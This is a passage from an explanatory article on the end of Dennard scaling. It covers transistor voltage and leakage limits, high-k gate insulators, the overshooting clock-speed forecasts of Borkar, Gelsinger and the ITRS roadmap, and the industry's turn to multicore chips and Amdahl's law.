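# The end of Dennard scaling and forecasts of hard limits on AI compute

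## What Dennard scaling was and why it ended

Dennard scaling is a rule about shrinking transistors, the electrical switches that computer chips contain by the billion. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by the same factor, the power that each unit of chip area gives off as heat stays constant, even though the area now holds more transistors and each of them switches faster. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out the rule, which came from work at IBM on cheaper memory chips. Chip makers could follow it until around 2005, and during that time shrinking the transistors let a chip run faster without running hotter.

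Engineers, industry bodies and academics have since made many forecasts about what would limit computing next. Most recently, some analysts have argued that the supply of electricity, the speed of memory or the links between chips will halt the growth of AI training runs, the computations that set a model's parameters. Such arguments can describe either a ceiling, which a given technology cannot exceed however much time or money anyone spends on it, or a rate limit, which restricts how fast something can expand and can be overcome with time and money. The breakdown of Dennard scaling involved a real ceiling, which the discoverers of the scaling had described thirty years before it mattered, but much of the breakdown was also a matter of engineering choice.

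### Transistors, clocks and switching power

The usual kind of transistor, the metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor (MOSFET), has three terminals, called the source, drain and gate. Current can flow from the source to the drain through a short stretch of silicon called the channel. The gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a very thin insulating layer. A high enough voltage on the gate creates an electric field that draws electrons into the channel, which turns the transistor on. Without that voltage, the channel has almost no free electrons and the transistor is off. The gate voltage at which the transistor turns on is its threshold voltage.

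Modern chips use CMOS, which pairs transistors of two opposite types so that one blocks the current whenever the other lets it through. In *The High-k Solution*, Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007), four Intel engineers, note that such a circuit should draw power only while its transistors are switching, but imply that real circuits fall short of this.

A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal. The clock frequency is the number of steps per second, so a 3-gigahertz processor takes three billion steps each second. In each step, a signal passes through a chain of logic circuits, and each circuit adds a small delay. Designers can therefore raise the frequency by making each circuit faster, as smaller transistors do, or by putting fewer circuits into each step.

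Switching costs energy. The wires and transistor gates that a circuit drives have to fill with charge and empty again, and their capacitance, C, measures how much charge they hold per volt. Filling them to a voltage V and emptying them turns an energy of C × V² into heat. Multiply that by the clock frequency f, and by the fraction of the circuits that switch in a given step, and the result is the switching power of the chip:

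P = activity × C × V² × f

Kim, Austin and colleagues (2003), in *Leakage Current*, include a second term in the formula, V × I, where I is the leakage, the current that flows through transistors that are supposed to be off. For a long time engineers could neglect leakage. They also note that because the voltage is squared in the first term, halving it cuts switching power to a quarter, which made lowering the voltage designers' best way to reduce power.

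### The rules of 1974

In 1970 IBM's research managers wanted a semiconductor memory to fill the gap between slow disks and expensive main memory, at about a thousandth of what main memory then cost per bit. Critchlow, who managed the department that took this on, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that the target required shrinking existing transistors fivefold, to dimensions of about one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre). He and Robert Dennard decided to shrink a large transistor they understood well rather than design such a small one from scratch. They would keep the electric fields inside it the same, which ought to make the smaller device no less reliable. A few days later Dennard and his colleague Fritz Gaensslen had derived the theory.

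The recipe uses a single factor, κ (kappa), which is greater than 1:

- Divide every dimension by κ, including vertical ones such as the thickness of the gate insulator.
- Divide every voltage by κ, the threshold voltage included.
- Multiply the doping by κ. Doping is the concentration of impurity atoms that engineers add to silicon to control how it conducts.

Electric field is voltage over distance, so dividing both by κ leaves it unchanged, and electrons move through the smaller channel at the same speed. The increased doping counters a side effect of short channels. Zones that the electric field has cleared of mobile charge surround the source and drain. If these zones take up much of the channel, the threshold voltage drops and the drain begins to turn on a transistor that only the gate should control. Heavier doping and lower voltage together thin the zones by a factor of κ, the same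 as the channel length.

Current falls by a factor of κ. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls by κ²/κ = κ. The delay of a circuit is the time its current needs to deliver the charge, C × V / I, which also falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ². The area of the circuit also falls by κ², so power per unit area stays constant.

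| Quantity | After scaling by κ |
|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/κ |
| Doping | κ |
| Voltage | 1/κ |
| Current | 1/κ |
| Capacitance | 1/κ |
| Delay per circuit | 1/κ |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 |

Critchlow explains that with κ = 5, a chip of the same size holds 25 times as many circuits, runs five times as fast and gives off no more heat.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by shrinking a transistor fivefold. The original, a design typical of commercial chips, had a channel 5 microns long, a gate insulator 1000 ångströms thick (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre) and a threshold voltage of about 2 volts. The small version had a 1-micron channel and a 200-ångström insulator. They measured how the current in each device varied with voltage, and the two sets of curves were very similar when the small device's were plotted on axes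 reduced fivefold. The threshold voltage also fell by the expected factor of five. They thought the exact match of the currents was luck, because they did not know the channel lengths precisely and because electrons in larger test devices moved about ten per cent less easily in the more heavily doped silicon.

Other engineers found the thin insulator hard to believe. Critchlow quotes Dennard recalling that his mention of 200 ångströms at a 1972 conference in Washington drew "a lot of laughter", because many people thought 1000 was near the practical limit. The 1974 paper relaxed the requirement by using ion implantation, which fires dopant atoms to a controlled depth. This let the group use a 350-ångström insulator and still expect about the same speed and power.

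Wires, unlike transistors, do not get faster as they shrink. When a wire's length falls by a factor of κ and its cross-section by κ², its resistance rises by κ, and a signal takes no less time to travel along it. Dennard and colleagues listed this as a problem, though a relatively minor one at the sizes then in use.

### One generation in numbers

With each new manufacturing generation, chip makers shrink linear dimensions to about 0.7 times their previous size, which halves the area of a circuit. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999), Borkar, who directed Intel's circuit research laboratory, calculates how one such step changes the power of an existing design. The table extends his calculation to a chip that uses the freed area for a second copy of the same circuits.

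| | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per circuit | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per circuit | about 0.5 | 1 |
| Circuits in the same area | 2 | 2 |
| Power in the same area | about 1 | 2 |

*Dennard Scaling and Implications* (US National Research Council, 2012) gives the change in power density per generation as κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1, where the factors are the changes in the number of circuits, their capacitance, the clock frequency and the square of the voltage. If voltage stays fixed, the last factor becomes 1 and power density grows by κ² every generation. With κ² equal to 2, five such generations would multiply power density by 32.

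Chip makers nonetheless kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for about fifteen years from the mid-1970s, because customers' systems used it and everyone wanted compatible parts. Borkar's data on Intel processors show a constant voltage until the 0.8-micron generation. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) puts the change a little later, at 0.5 microns in the mid-1990s. It also explains that the industry could tolerate several generations of rising heat because it switched to CMOS during the 1980s, and a CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of one in the older technology.

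Voltages came down only when it was spent. Horowitz and colleagues find that the supply voltage then followed a line of about 10 volts per micron of feature size, which gives 2.5 volts at 0.25 microns and 1.3 volts at 0.13. It left that line at the 130-nanometre generation, or one generation earlier in the fastest processors. By this dating, the industry followed Dennard's voltage rule for about seven years, from 1994 to 2001, or for about a decade if the first cuts came around 1990, as Critchlow has it. Even then, it did not follow the rule very strictly. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) plots electric field strength in fast transistors against channel length. The 1974 rule would have held the field constant, but over many generations the field had risen with one over the square root of the length, so voltage had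 fallen only with the square root of the length. On that trend, cutting a channel to 0.7 of its length lowers the voltage by about 16 per cent, where the 1974 rule prescribes 30.

Power density rose even while Dennard scaling lasted. Horowitz and colleagues put the increase at thirtyfold, mainly because of rising clock frequency. Transistor scaling alone would have allowed 43 per cent more frequency per generation, but designers got about 100 per cent by improving the circuits and putting fewer of them into each clock step. Around 1999 to 2001, engineers extrapolated trends like these and projected chips that would give off thousands of watts. Designers could reverse their choice to raise the clock so quickly, but the voltage problem was harder to solve.

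### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard scaling works only if the threshold voltage falls along with the supply voltage. A transistor's current depends on the difference between the two, so lowering only the supply voltage makes it slower. Kim and colleagues give an approximate formula in which speed is proportional to (V − Vth)^1.3 / V, where V is the supply voltage and Vth is the threshold voltage. By this formula, a transistor with a 1-volt supply and a 0.3-volt threshold loses about 31 per cent of its speed if the supply drops to 0.7 volts and the threshold stays the same. If the threshold also drops in proportion, to 0.21 volts, the loss is about 10 per cent, which shrinking the transistor can more than make up.

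The trouble is what a low threshold does to a transistor that is off. The off state is an energy barrier between source and drain, and its height is proportional to the threshold voltage. Heat gives the electrons in the source a spread of energies, so a few of them always have enough to get over, and the number that do so rises exponentially as the barrier comes down. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, gives the slope of that exponential as

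S = m × ln 10 × kT/q

where S is the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold, k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and q the charge of an electron. The factor m, usually 1.2 to 1.3, reflects how imperfectly the gate controls the channel. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, so S cannot fall below about 60 millivolts, and real transistors manage around 80. Borkar used 80 millivolts at 30°C and 100 at 100°C, which is closer to the temperature of a chip at work. The supply voltage does not appear in the formula. The transistor's geometry enters only through a ratio of two thicknesses inside m, and shrinking both together leaves that ratio as it was.

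In Dennard's own devices, a fivefold shrink lowered the threshold voltage from 2 volts to 0.4. Current falls tenfold for every 80 millivolts the gate voltage drops below threshold, so a transistor with a 0.4-volt threshold still passes 100,000 times less current when off than at threshold. A second fivefold shrink by the same rules would lower the threshold to 0.08 volts, and the transistor would then pass a tenth of its threshold current when off, too much for it to work well as a switch.

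Chip makers met the problem well before that point because a chip has so many transistors. Taur considered a chip with 100 million of them and allowed each an average leakage of a few hundredths of a microampere when off. That adds up to a few amperes, or a few watts at 1 volt. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 volts would raise the leakage power to tens of watts, and lowering it by another 0.1 volts would raise it to hundreds. The switching power of a high-end processor was then 50 to 100 watts. He concluded that the threshold could not go much below 0.2 volts on a hot chip. Since fast circuits need a supply voltage several times the threshold, the supply would level off at about 1 volt.

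Borkar had reached the same problem by assuming that the threshold voltage would fall 15 per cent per generation and off-current would rise fivefold. With total transistor width growing and supply voltage falling, a chip's leakage power would also rise about fivefold per generation, or 125-fold over three generations, while its switching power stayed level. Bohr and colleagues later put the actual rise in off-current nearer threefold per generation, which is still exponential. Leakage also heats the chip, and a hotter chip leaks more, as Kim and colleagues note.

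The stall at about 1 volt is therefore a design compromise rather than a physical limit. Horowitz and colleagues assume that designers choose the supply and threshold voltages to get the most speed for a given energy. At the best setting, leakage energy is about 30 per cent of switching energy, so the large leakage of fast chips in the early 2000s was deliberate. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues placed the turning point for high-performance chips at the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. Beyond it, lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would have raised total power for the same performance. Circuits can run at far lower voltages if speed does not matter, and Critchlow cites work from 1972 on slow circuits that could operate at 0.2 volts. The physical limit is the 60-millivolt slope, which applies to any transistor that works by letting electrons over a barrier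 at room temperature. Research transistors that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC presented in 2024 were still above it, with a slope of 74 to 76 millivolts according to Semiconductor Digest.

### The gate insulator and what high-k materials fixed

Meanwhile, a second leakage current had appeared, through the gate insulator. The rules call for a thinner insulator every generation. Dennard's audience had thought a 200-ångström layer of silicon dioxide impossible, but by 2003 the layer was down to 12 ångströms, about five atoms thick. Electrons can cross a layer that thin without having the energy normally needed, a quantum effect known as tunnelling. Bohr and colleagues report that a small tunnelling current first appeared in the chips of 2001 and had grown about a hundredfold two years later. Lowering the voltage would have helped little, since Taur's measurements showed that tunnelling through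 films this thin is rather insensitive to voltage. Intel kept the same thickness for its next generation, the 65-nanometre chips.

A different insulating material could remedy this leak. Control of the channel depends on the insulating layer's capacitance, which is determined by its thickness and the material's dielectric constant, k. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4. An insulator with twice that k can be twice as thick and still draw the same charge into the channel, and the extra thickness blocks the tunnelling.

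Finding a usable high-k insulator took about a decade. Intel and other large chip makers began looking in the mid-1990s. Many candidates trapped charge at their surfaces until Intel's engineers learned to deposit hafnium-based and zirconium-based films one atomic layer at a time. With a silicon gate on top of the new materials, however, transistors needed too much voltage to turn on, and electrons moved slowly through them. Replacing the silicon gate with a metal one solved these problems, and Intel put the combination into production at 45 nanometres in late 2007. Kim and colleagues had written in 2003 that high-k insulators could bring gate leakage under control by 2010, so the industry overcame this limit slightly earlier than a fairly optimistic forecast.

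High-k insulators cut leakage through the gate by more than a factor of ten, but they did not lower the minimum of about 60 millivolts of gate voltage needed for each tenfold cut in subthreshold current at room temperature. Compared with the 65-nanometre generation, Intel's new transistors offered either 25 per cent more current at the same source-to-drain leakage or less than a fifth of the leakage at the same current. This was a large but one-time improvement, and it did not restore the earlier pattern of threshold and supply voltages falling together every two years.

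### A limit on record since 1974

Dennard and colleagues had already described this problem in their 1974 paper, which identifies the current below threshold as the one area in which the devices "fail to scale". They found that its slope was the same for the small transistor as for the large one. They considered dividing the absolute temperature by κ as well, which for κ = 5 would mean running the chip at about 60 degrees above absolute zero. They rejected the idea because electrons move much more easily in cold silicon, which would upset the scaling rule for current. For devices at room temperature, they wrote, "one must accept" that the behaviour below threshold does not scale.

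Dennard and his colleagues raised leakage only as a concern for dynamic memory chips, where each cell stores a bit as a small charge behind a transistor that is off, and leakage drains the charge away. They did not connect it with the heat of a whole processor, and at the time they had little reason to. They published the mechanism of the breakdown thirty years early but did not predict its date, which depended on how many transistors a chip would hold, how long the industry would stay at 5 volts and how much leakage designers would accept.

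Two articles from 1999 show how hard it was to judge when Dennard scaling would end, even a few years beforehand. In April, Critchlow named the threshold voltage as one of the two basic limitations of scaling, but noted that circuit designers had learned to live with larger off-currents and that thresholds could now go lower than had seemed practical a few years before. That summer, Borkar wrote that leakage would become a significant part of total power. Both assessments fit the evidence available at the time. Within about five years, the supply voltage had almost stopped falling.

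Later writers disagree on the year Dennard scaling ended, which is natural because it slowed before it stopped. Horowitz and colleagues see the supply voltage levelling off from the 130-nanometre generation, which was in production around 2001. SemiWiki's report of a talk by Tahir Ghani, one of the Intel engineers behind the high-k transistor, gives 2005, which is the usual date. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a February 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code, gives 2007, when clock frequencies had stopped rising.

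### Moore's law is a different claim

The end of Dennard scaling and the end of Moore's law are separate events, though people often speak of them as one. Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is an observation about how many transistors manufacturers can put on a chip, a number that has doubled roughly every two years for most of its history. It does not cover voltage or heat, whereas Dennard scaling concerns the power that those transistors use. Transistors kept shrinking after the voltage stalled. Intel's first 45-nanometre processors, from 2007, had 410 million transistors in the dual-core version and 820 million in the quad-core version.

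Transistor counts kept rising for years after 2005 because designers could limit power without Dennard scaling, though Shape of Code dates a slowdown in the shrinking to around 2014. Shape of Code calls Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law, because a chip with ever more transistors and no fall in power per transistor would eventually melt. This assumes that every transistor keeps switching as often as before and that the clock keeps speeding up, but neither is necessary. In the fixed-voltage column of the table above, power doubles because the frequency also rises by 43 per cent. At a constant frequency, the same two circuits use about 1.4 times the power, and designers can reduce that further by letting parts of the chip idle.

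Chip designers had to limit clock speeds. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the move to parallel chips, which spread work over many slower cores, to limits on power.

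## The forecasts of 20-gigahertz processors

Between 1999 and 2001, Intel engineers and the chip industry's shared roadmap forecast clock speeds for 2010 ranging from 11 to 30 gigahertz, though they also warned that heat would soon become a main obstacle. Ordinary processors on sale in 2010 ran at about 3 to 4 gigahertz.

### Borkar's 2,000-watt chip

The 1999 article in which Borkar worked out how one manufacturing generation changes a chip's power also carries the sum forward to 2010. Borkar took four trends from Intel's processors and assumed that each would continue with every generation:

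- Clock frequency doubles.
- Supply voltage falls by 30 per cent.
- Chip area grows by 25 per cent.
- The capacitance that each unit of area switches grows by 30 to 35 per cent.

Multiplying these factors (2 × 0.7² × 1.25 × about 1.33) gives roughly 1.6 times more power per generation, or 16 to 20 times more after six generations. Borkar's curve therefore rose from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010. He wrote that power could reach about 10,000 watts if the voltage did not fall. His factors give more than 100,000 watts at constant voltage, so the 10,000-watt curve presumably assumes that the voltage falls slowly. Neither of Borkar's figures includes leakage.

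Borkar did not expect anyone to build such a chip. He used the projection to argue that designers would have to limit chip size. A chip 15 millimetres on a side would stay around 100 watts, and one 22 millimetres on a side would use about 200 watts. He thought both power levels were realistic targets.

Borkar was right about the power. By 2011 processors had settled at about 120 watts because of the cost of packages and cooling, according to *System Drivers* (2011), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which chip makers around the world wrote together to plan their research. He was wrong about how designers would stay within that limit. They stopped raising the clock frequency and let chips grow. Kahng notes in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) that server processors had grown to about 530 square millimetres, or 23 millimetres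 on a side, slightly larger than Borkar's large chip. Borkar had listed a lower frequency among the ways to cut power, but his recommendation was about chip size.

### Gelsinger's warning

In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, who ran processor architecture at Intel, gave a keynote talk to chip engineers in San Francisco. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), he repeated Borkar's extrapolation with slightly different trends. He assumed that every two years transistor counts and clock frequency would double and chips would grow by 14 per cent, while the supply voltage would fall only a little. The resulting power was too high for any practical use, and he concluded that "business as usual" would not work.

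He was blunter in the talk, according to The Register's report at the time, *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*. He told the audience that chips on their current path would match a nuclear reactor for heat by about 2010 and the sun's surface five years later. He admitted that Intel had contributed to the problem by sacrificing efficiency for higher frequencies, using larger transistors and doing less work in each clock step. He did not think Intel's engineers knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip.

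Heat was only part of his case. Designers were also getting less and less performance from the extra transistors they put into each processor, a pattern now known as Pollack's rule after Fred Pollack of Intel. A more elaborate processor design takes about twice the area of the one it replaces in the same manufacturing process and runs programs about 1.4 times as fast, so performance grows roughly with the square root of area. Two copies of the older design would fill the same area and give close to twice its performance, provided that the software can keep both busy. With four times the area, a single larger processor would give about twice the performance, and four copies of the older one would give close to four times.

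Gelsinger proposed four remedies:

- **Special-purpose logic.** Circuits built for one kind of work use less power for that work than general-purpose ones. Intel's processors already had instructions that applied one operation to several numbers at once.
- **Several processors on one chip.** On server workloads made of many separate transactions, performance would grow almost in proportion to area. The processors would rarely all reach full power together, and the chip could slow itself down if they did.
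- **Multithreading.** One processor appears to software as two or more, so it can work on a second task while the first waits for data. By Intel's estimate this added about 10 per cent to the logic and could raise throughput by more than 30 per cent.
- **Larger caches.** A cache is memory on the processor chip itself. Memory circuits use about a tenth of the power of logic, and each piece of data already in the cache saves a trip to main memory, during which a processor could have carried out hundreds of instructions.

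Processor makers later used all four. Gelsinger's paper is the best of these forecasts as a guide to how designers would deal with heat.

### What he predicted for 2010

The same paper ends with a prediction for the microprocessor of 2010.

| | Forecast in 2001 | Outcome in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1 billion | Reached |
| Clock frequency | 20 to 30 GHz | About 3 to 4 GHz |
| Operations per second | More than 1 trillion | Reached by graphics processors |

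The transistor forecast was, if anything, too low, since Intel's four-core processors of 2007 already had 820 million transistors. The forecast clock speed was five to ten times too high.

The third forecast came true, but with lower clock speeds and more parallel work than Gelsinger expected. At 20 to 30 gigahertz, a processor must complete 33 to 50 operations per clock step to reach a trillion per second, so he was already counting on a good deal of parallel work. At 3.5 gigahertz, it must complete nearly 290. Ordinary processors of 2010 fell far short of that, but graphics processors, which have hundreds of arithmetic units working in parallel, passed a trillion operations per second.

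Nobody built the 20-gigahertz version because it would have run too hot. A chip that uses 120 watts at 3.5 gigahertz would use nearly 700 watts at 20 gigahertz if its voltage stayed the same. It would also need a higher voltage to switch that fast, which would raise the power further.

Gelsinger had reason to distrust low forecasts because one of his own had fallen short. In 1989 he and colleagues at Intel extended 20 years of data to forecast that a microprocessor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors, run at more than 250 megahertz and execute more than 750 million instructions per second. By 2001 the fastest clocks ran at around 1.7 gigahertz, nearly seven times that forecast, and Gelsinger wrote that Intel had clearly underestimated what was possible. Frequency had risen about fiftyfold over the preceding decade, and he attributed a factor of about 13 to better manufacturing and a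 factor of about 4 to better design.

He set his figure for 2010 below the trend, but it was still far too high. A clock speed of 1.7 gigahertz in 2001, doubling every two years, would reach about 38 gigahertz in 2010.

### The industry roadmap

The roadmap (ITRS) carried more weight than any one engineer's forecast. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition, and makers of manufacturing equipment, materials and design software used the roadmap to decide what to develop. Each edition covered the next 15 years, and a new one came out every odd-numbered year.

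Until 2000, the ITRS assumed that clock frequency would keep doubling with every generation, which relied on designers putting less and less logic into each clock cycle. Engineers measure this logic in gate delays, where one gate delay is the time a simple circuit needs to drive four copies of itself. A clock cycle lasted about 32 gate delays at the 180-nanometre generation and about 26 at 130 nanometres.

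ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) held that this shortening would have to stop, for three reasons. Circuits cannot generate a clean clock pulse shorter than 6 to 8 gate delays. Storing the results at the end of each step takes up to 3 gate delays, which is a larger share of a shorter step. Basic operations, such as adding two 64-bit numbers, take 14 to 16 gate delays. ITRS therefore fixed the clock step at 16 gate delays from the 90-nanometre generation onwards. After that, clock speed would rise only as fast as transistor speed, about 17 per cent a year.

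*ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives the clock speeds that followed from this. Andrew Kahng, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, chaired the group responsible for them. The table compares them with the figures in ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) and the rates in Kahng's later account.

| Edition | Growth per year | 2007 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2001 | about 41%, if a generation takes two years | | | |
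| 2001 | about 26% to 2007, then about 17% | 6.7 GHz | 11.5 GHz | 28.8 GHz |
| 2007 | 8% | 4.7 GHz | 5.9 GHz | 9.2 GHz |
| Planned from 2013 | 4% | | | |

The 2001 edition forecast slower growth in the long run but higher clock speeds for the next few years. The 1999 edition had forecast 3.5 gigahertz in 2004 and 4.15 in 2005, according to Design & Reuse (2001), a trade news site. The 2001 edition raised these forecasts to 4.0 and 5.2.

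Outside the industry, Vikas Agarwal and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin had forecast in 2000 that wires would make performance grow much more slowly than before. Wires do not get faster as they shrink, so as clock cycles shorten, a signal crosses less of the chip in each one. Designers then have to slow the clock or accept that a processor spends more cycles waiting for signals. ITRS removed wires from its clock model in 2001, reasoning that designers could let a signal take several cycles to cross a long wire, as Intel had done in the Pentium 4. This keeps the clock fast, but the delay still slows the program. Agarwal and colleagues were right that the performance of single processors would soon grow more slowly, although heat stopped clock speeds from rising before wires could.

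### When heat became a reason

ITRS gave three reasons in 2001 for slower clocks, and none of them was heat. In a separate passage of the same chapter, it warned that affordable packages could not go on supporting such high voltages and frequencies, and that processors built in the existing way would exceed the power limit of their packages more than twentyfold by 2016, the end of the forecast period. The clock table did not reflect this warning and forecast 28.8 gigahertz for that year.

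Two years later, ITRS's *System Drivers* (2003) added heat to the list. One of its four reasons for slower clocks is that the limit on how much heat an affordable package can remove discourages very short clock steps. Yet in the same edition ITRS cited progress in circuit design and cut the clock step in its model from 16 gate delays to 12, which raises the frequency by a third. It also raised its estimate of how much heat a package could eventually handle from 50 watts per square centimetre to 200, and the predicted excess over the package limit shrank from more than twentyfold to nearly fourfold.

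The race for higher clock speeds ended in 2004, when Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, then dropped a 4-gigahertz version of the Pentium 4 and turned to chips with two processor cores. The 2001 roadmap had predicted a clock speed of 3.99 gigahertz for that year, so its forecast was still close when the trend broke.

ITRS was slow to react. In July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, who sat on the roadmap's committee, called that year's proposal "significantly more aggressive" than earlier ones on several measures of scaling, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), though he did not name clock speed among them. The 2005 edition kept the 12-gate-delay step and the same four reasons for it, and its forecast clock speed kept rising as fast as transistor speed through 2020.

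Power first determined the clock forecast in 2007, when the ITRS assumed that a processor could use no more than about 200 watts and cut its projected yearly growth in clock speed from 17 per cent to 8. It cited the slowdown already visible in products and the need to trade speed against power. The engineers responsible for transistors then found that even a slower rate of improvement, 13 per cent a year, would cause too much current leakage. Kahng therefore expected clock speed to grow by 4 per cent a year from 2013.

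### Why the warnings did not change the numbers

The way ITRS calculated the clock speed explains much of the error. The 2001 edition forecast a basic transistor delay of 0.39 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for 2010. A gate delay is about 14 times that, or 5.5 picoseconds. A clock cycle of 16 gate delays lasts 87 picoseconds, which gives a frequency of 11.4 gigahertz, almost exactly the published 11.5. The calculation did not include power, so even an engineer convinced that heat was the coming problem would have gotten 11.5 gigahertz from it.

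The transistor delay was also doubtful, because it depended on voltages that transistors never reached. The 2001 edition had the supply voltage of fast processors falling to 0.7 volts in 2007 and 0.6 volts in 2010. Six years later, ITRS gave 1.1 and 1.0 volts for the same years. Switching energy is proportional to the square of voltage, so each switch in 2010 would use about 2.8 times as much energy as the earlier plan implied.

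| High-performance transistors, 2001 edition | 2001 | 2007 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage (volts) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Threshold voltage (volts) | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Leakage (microamperes per micron of width) | 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

To keep transistors fast at such low supply voltages, ITRS projected that the threshold voltage would fall almost to zero and leakage would rise 300-fold by 2010. The next year, Taur argued that the threshold could not go much below 0.2 volts on a hot chip. The roadmap's contributors knew that this was a problem, and Kahng lists serious leakage power among the challenges for these same transistors. The contributors kept the thresholds because the goal for fast transistors was to keep improving speed by 17 per cent a year, as in the past.

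Different groups wrote the parts of the roadmap, and each took the others' targets as given. ITRS acknowledged in 2001 that engineers had been treating past clock trends as a requirement for future transistors, which led them to specify very leaky ones. The clock forecast was then based on the speed of those transistors. This process did not require anyone to check whether a whole chip built this way could be cooled, although the chapter on processors made clear that it could not.

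The roadmap's numbers were also meant as requirements for suppliers rather than as pure predictions, and the tables marked in red any requirement that had no known solution. In 2002, Kahng named the tension between "requirement" and "prediction" as one of the roadmap's difficulties. The clearest case came in 2007, when product clock speeds were already flattening. Kahng recalls that the group thought a forecast of no growth would hold back innovation that other kinds of chips needed, so it published growth of 8 per cent a year, deliberately above the trend. To keep power constant at that rate, the group had to assume that the share of a chip's circuits switching at any moment would fall by 5 per cent a year, an assumption Kahng himself calls "magic".

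Gelsinger's 20 to 30 gigahertz was still a mistake, because he offered it as a plain prediction. But he and his colleagues had extrapolated carefully in 1989 and come out far too low. Engineers had also laughed at Dennard's thin insulator in 1972, and the industry later made much thinner ones. By 2001, people in the industry had seen many forecasts of limits fail and very few succeed, so a bold forecast seemed safer than a cautious one.

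A designer can keep a chip within a power limit by restricting its size, the fraction of it that is switching, the voltage or the frequency. Borkar expected designers to restrict chip size. In 2001 the ITRS expected them to cut the amount of logic or its activity, but a footnote in the same edition contained a calculation that favored lowering the frequency. Two processor cores running at half the frequency and half the voltage do as much work as one at full speed, if the work divides evenly between them, and use a quarter of the switching power. This saving comes entirely from the lower voltage, so it is much smaller when the voltage is stuck near 1 volt. Even so, a slower clock allowed designers to lower the voltage somewhat and use the growing number of transistors for more cores.

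## The move to many cores and the forecasts about it

A core is a complete processor that shares its chip with others like it. When clock speeds stopped rising, chip makers used the extra transistors of each new generation to add cores, as Gelsinger had urged in 2001. Two forecasts about this change drew wide attention. The first, made in 2005 and again in 2011, was mostly right that ordinary software would no longer get much faster by itself. The second, also from 2011, was that the gains from adding cores would soon run out too. It fits programs that must finish one task quickly, but chip makers changed several things the forecasters had held fixed, and servers went on gaining cores.

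### Why two slower cores beat one fast one

A core that runs at 4 gigahertz on a 1-volt supply, with a threshold voltage of 0.3 volts, might use 100 watts for switching and lose another 30 to leakage. If the supply drops to 0.7 volts and the threshold stays the same, the speed formula of Kim and colleagues gives a clock rate 69 per cent of the original. Switching power falls to 0.7² × 0.69, or 34 per cent, and leakage power falls roughly in line with the voltage, to about 21 watts. Two of these slower cores would together use about 110 watts, compared with 130 for the fast one, and could do up to 38 per cent more work if the work divides evenly between them.

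| | One fast core | Two slow cores |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 1.0 V | 0.7 V |
| Clock frequency | 4.0 GHz | 2.8 GHz |
| Switching power | 100 W | 68 W |
| Leakage power | 30 W | 42 W |
| Total power | 130 W | 110 W |
| Work per second | 1 | 1.38 |

The two cores together do 38 per cent more work on 15 per cent less power, if the work divides evenly between them. They also take up twice the silicon, which was cheap as long as each generation doubled the number of transistors. As in the ITRS's two-core calculation of 2001, the whole saving comes from the lower voltage.

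Simpler cores save power too. The National Research Council cites data on Intel's processors from the i486 of 1989 to the Pentium 4 of 2000. After adjusting for improvements in manufacturing, power rose in proportion to performance raised to an exponent of 1.73. On that basis, a Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as an i486 but used 23 times the power, so each instruction used about four times as much energy. Running 23 of the older cores would take the same power as one Pentium 4 and do nearly four times the work. Much of the extra energy in a complex core goes into running instructions early, based on a guess about what the program will do next, and the core discards that work when the guess is wrong.

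The Council estimated that simpler cores could cut the energy of an instruction by at most a factor of about 10, because past that point a core loses speed faster than it saves energy. Lowering the voltage runs into the same leakage problem that ended Dennard scaling. Once the supply voltage stops falling, each generation cuts the energy of a switch by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2.8 under Dennard scaling. A chip with a fixed power budget can then do 1.4 times as much work per second with each generation. Over five generations, its work per second grows by a factor of 5.4, whereas Dennard scaling would have given 172. The Council therefore found in 2011 that power would limit even chips with many cores within a decade.

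### Amdahl's law

Many cores help only with work that can proceed in parallel. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the rest of the program sets a limit. If a fraction f of a program's running time can spread over N cores and the remainder has to run on one core, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If 95 per cent of a program can run in parallel, 64 cores speed it up by a factor of about 15, which is 1/(0.05 + 0.95/64). An unlimited number of cores would speed it up by a factor of 20, because the remaining 5 per cent takes the same time however many cores there are.

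| Parallel share of the program | 4 cores | 64 cores | 192 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 39 | 66 | 100 |

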